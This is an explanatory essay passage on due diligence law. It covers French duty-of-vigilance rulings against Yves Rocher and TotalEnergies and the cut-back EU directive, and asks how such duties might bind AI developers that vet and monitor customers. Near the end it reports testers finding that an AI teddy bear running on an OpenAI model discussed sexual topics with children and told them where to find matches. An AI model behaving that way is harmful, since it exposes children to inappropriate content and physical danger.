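Critics of due diligence laws expect companies to hire consultants and publish a plan without changing what they do. The French cases partly support this view. In December 2023, the Paris court ordered the postal service, La Poste, to redo its risk map because it was too general to show which dangers mattered most. An appeal court agreed in 2025. By then the French law was eight years old, and no company had paid compensation to any victim under it.

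On 12 March 2026, a Paris court made the first award of damages under the law, against the cosmetics company Yves Rocher, according to Flichy Grangé's *Groundbreaking ruling on France’s Duty of Vigilance law* (2026). In 2018 the company's Turkish subsidiary had dismissed workers who joined a trade union. The parent company's plans for 2017 and 2018 had analysed the risks from suppliers but not those from subsidiaries, according to the court's press release, *Jugement du 12 mars 2026 dans l’affaire dite « Yves Rocher »* (Tribunal judiciaire de Paris, 2026).

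Causation was difficult to establish because an omission from a plan does not directly cause dismissals. The court reasoned that Yves Rocher had enough information to identify the risk to union members. The company also said it had stepped in as soon as the crisis began, which the court took as an admission that it had the power to intervene. The court therefore concluded that the company could have prevented the dismissals if it had taken the risk seriously. The same reasoning would fit the clinic case, where M knew about the weakness and could have warned I by email.

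The sums were tiny, though. Of 81 former workers who sued, 72 had accepted a settlement in 2019 and could no longer claim. The other nine received €8,000 between them, or less than €900 each. The union got €40,000, and the campaign groups got the symbolic euro they had asked for. Compared with the cost of supervising subsidiaries, these amounts give a company little financial reason to change.

On 25 June 2026 the same court ruled that TotalEnergies' plan was incomplete because it left out the emissions from burning the oil and gas the company sells (*Jugement du 25 juin 2026* (Tribunal judiciaire de Paris, 2026)). The company has six months to add these emissions to its risk map and include measures to deal with them, and the order applies despite its appeal. Debevoise's *French Duty of Vigilance Law* (2026) notes that the court used TotalEnergies' own disclosures against it, so a vigilance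 law can give some legal weight to what a company publishes voluntarily.

But the judges said they could not dictate detailed measures or set a target for the company. They can check that the measures are reasonable, concrete, suited to the risks and carried out. A court could therefore reject a plan that existed only on paper, but would probably have to accept a modest, sincere one. This limit seems right because judges don't know how to run an oil company, and it leaves ambitious standards to legislators.

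The ruling is also the strongest authority for extending the French duty to customers, whom the law does not mention. It may apply less readily to AI developers, because the court relied on an "inherent link" between producing oil and burning it. Almost every barrel of oil eventually releases a predictable amount of carbon dioxide, whereas very few uses of a language model hurt anyone. A developer could therefore fairly argue that harm by its customers is possible but not inherent. That argument would be weaker for a company that sold a voice-cloning tool and knew that many of its customers were fraudsters.

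### What remains of the European directive

The European Union adopted its own version, the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, in 2024 and cut it back in 2026, before it applied to anyone. The table shows the amended rules.

| Question | Amended rule |
|---|---|
| Which EU companies? | More than 5,000 employees and worldwide turnover above €1.5 billion |
| Which other companies? | Turnover above €1.5 billion within the EU, however many employees they have |
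| When? | Member states must pass national laws by 26 July 2028, and companies must comply by July 2029 |
| Highest fine | The cap is 3% of worldwide turnover |
| Compensation for victims | National law decides |
| Customers' use of the product | Not covered |

The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre cites a count of 2,907 companies that meet the new thresholds. They belong to 1,447 corporate groups, a third of which are headquartered outside the EU. Google, Meta and Microsoft all earn enough in Europe to qualify, so from 2029 they should have to examine how their suppliers treat data workers in places like Nairobi. The European Parliament's *Certain corporate sustainability reporting and due diligence requirements (Omnibus I)* explains that when several risks are equally likely or equally severe, a company may look first at its direct business partners. That could leave out labellers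 who work for a subcontractor's subcontractor.

The 2024 text would have given victims in every member state a right to sue for harm caused by a breach. The amendments removed that right, along with a requirement that national courts apply it even when foreign law would normally govern the case. Removing the requirement may matter more, because a court usually applies the law of the country where the injury happened. The Yves Rocher workers would probably have lost under Turkish law, because the company argued that their time to sue had run out. They won because the Paris court treated the French law as mandatory. A Kenyan labeller who sues in a member state other than France after 2029 may not have a mandatory law to rely on.

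Downstream of a company, the directive covers only businesses that distribute, transport or store its product on its behalf. It would not have required Microsoft to examine how Unit 8200 used its cloud, and it does not require M to ask how I uses the model. A victim's lawyer might argue that the directive would still cover harmful answers because running a hosted model is the developer's own activity and not its customer's, but no court has considered this argument.

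### Vetting a million customers

Under the Guiding Principles, a company with too many business relationships to examine them all should identify where the risk to people is greatest, because of the customer's situation or the kind of product, and begin there. This addresses developers' objection that they could never investigate everyone who uses their models.

Automated monitoring helps, but less than one might expect. Suppose M has a million customers, of whom 100 deliberately use its model to hurt people. A monitoring system detects 90 of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, which is 9,999 customers. The chance that a flagged customer is harmful is then

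90 / (90 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%

If M suspended everyone the system flagged, it would cut off about 111 innocent businesses for each harmful one. If staff instead spent half an hour on each flagged account, the work would take about 5,000 hours, or a year for three people, which a large developer can afford. The objection is right that vetting cannot catch everyone, since M would still miss ten of the harmful customers, but that does not make vetting pointless.

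A company can help careless customers more easily than it can catch malicious ones, because careless customers usually say what they are making. M knew from I's sign-up that its customer made health software. It could have sent its findings on infections to every customer that had ticked the same box, without vetting any of them.

Developers also need to act on complaints from outside. In November 2025, testers from the American consumer group PIRG found that an AI teddy bear running on an OpenAI model would discuss sexual topics and tell children where to find matches. OpenAI quickly suspended the toy's maker for breaking its rules, but it could have learned from the maker's description that the product was for children and asked to see the maker's tests before the bear went on sale.

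Vetting also has drawbacks for customers. A developer that monitors them closely will see confidential business information and sometimes medical information, and the ability to suspend them on suspicion gives it even more power over small companies. It should at least give reasons for a suspension and let the customer appeal to someone who did not make the original decision. Developers of open-weight models cannot vet or suspend their users because they do not know who they are. They must do their due diligence before release, by considering who is likely to misuse the model and whether they can make misuse harder.
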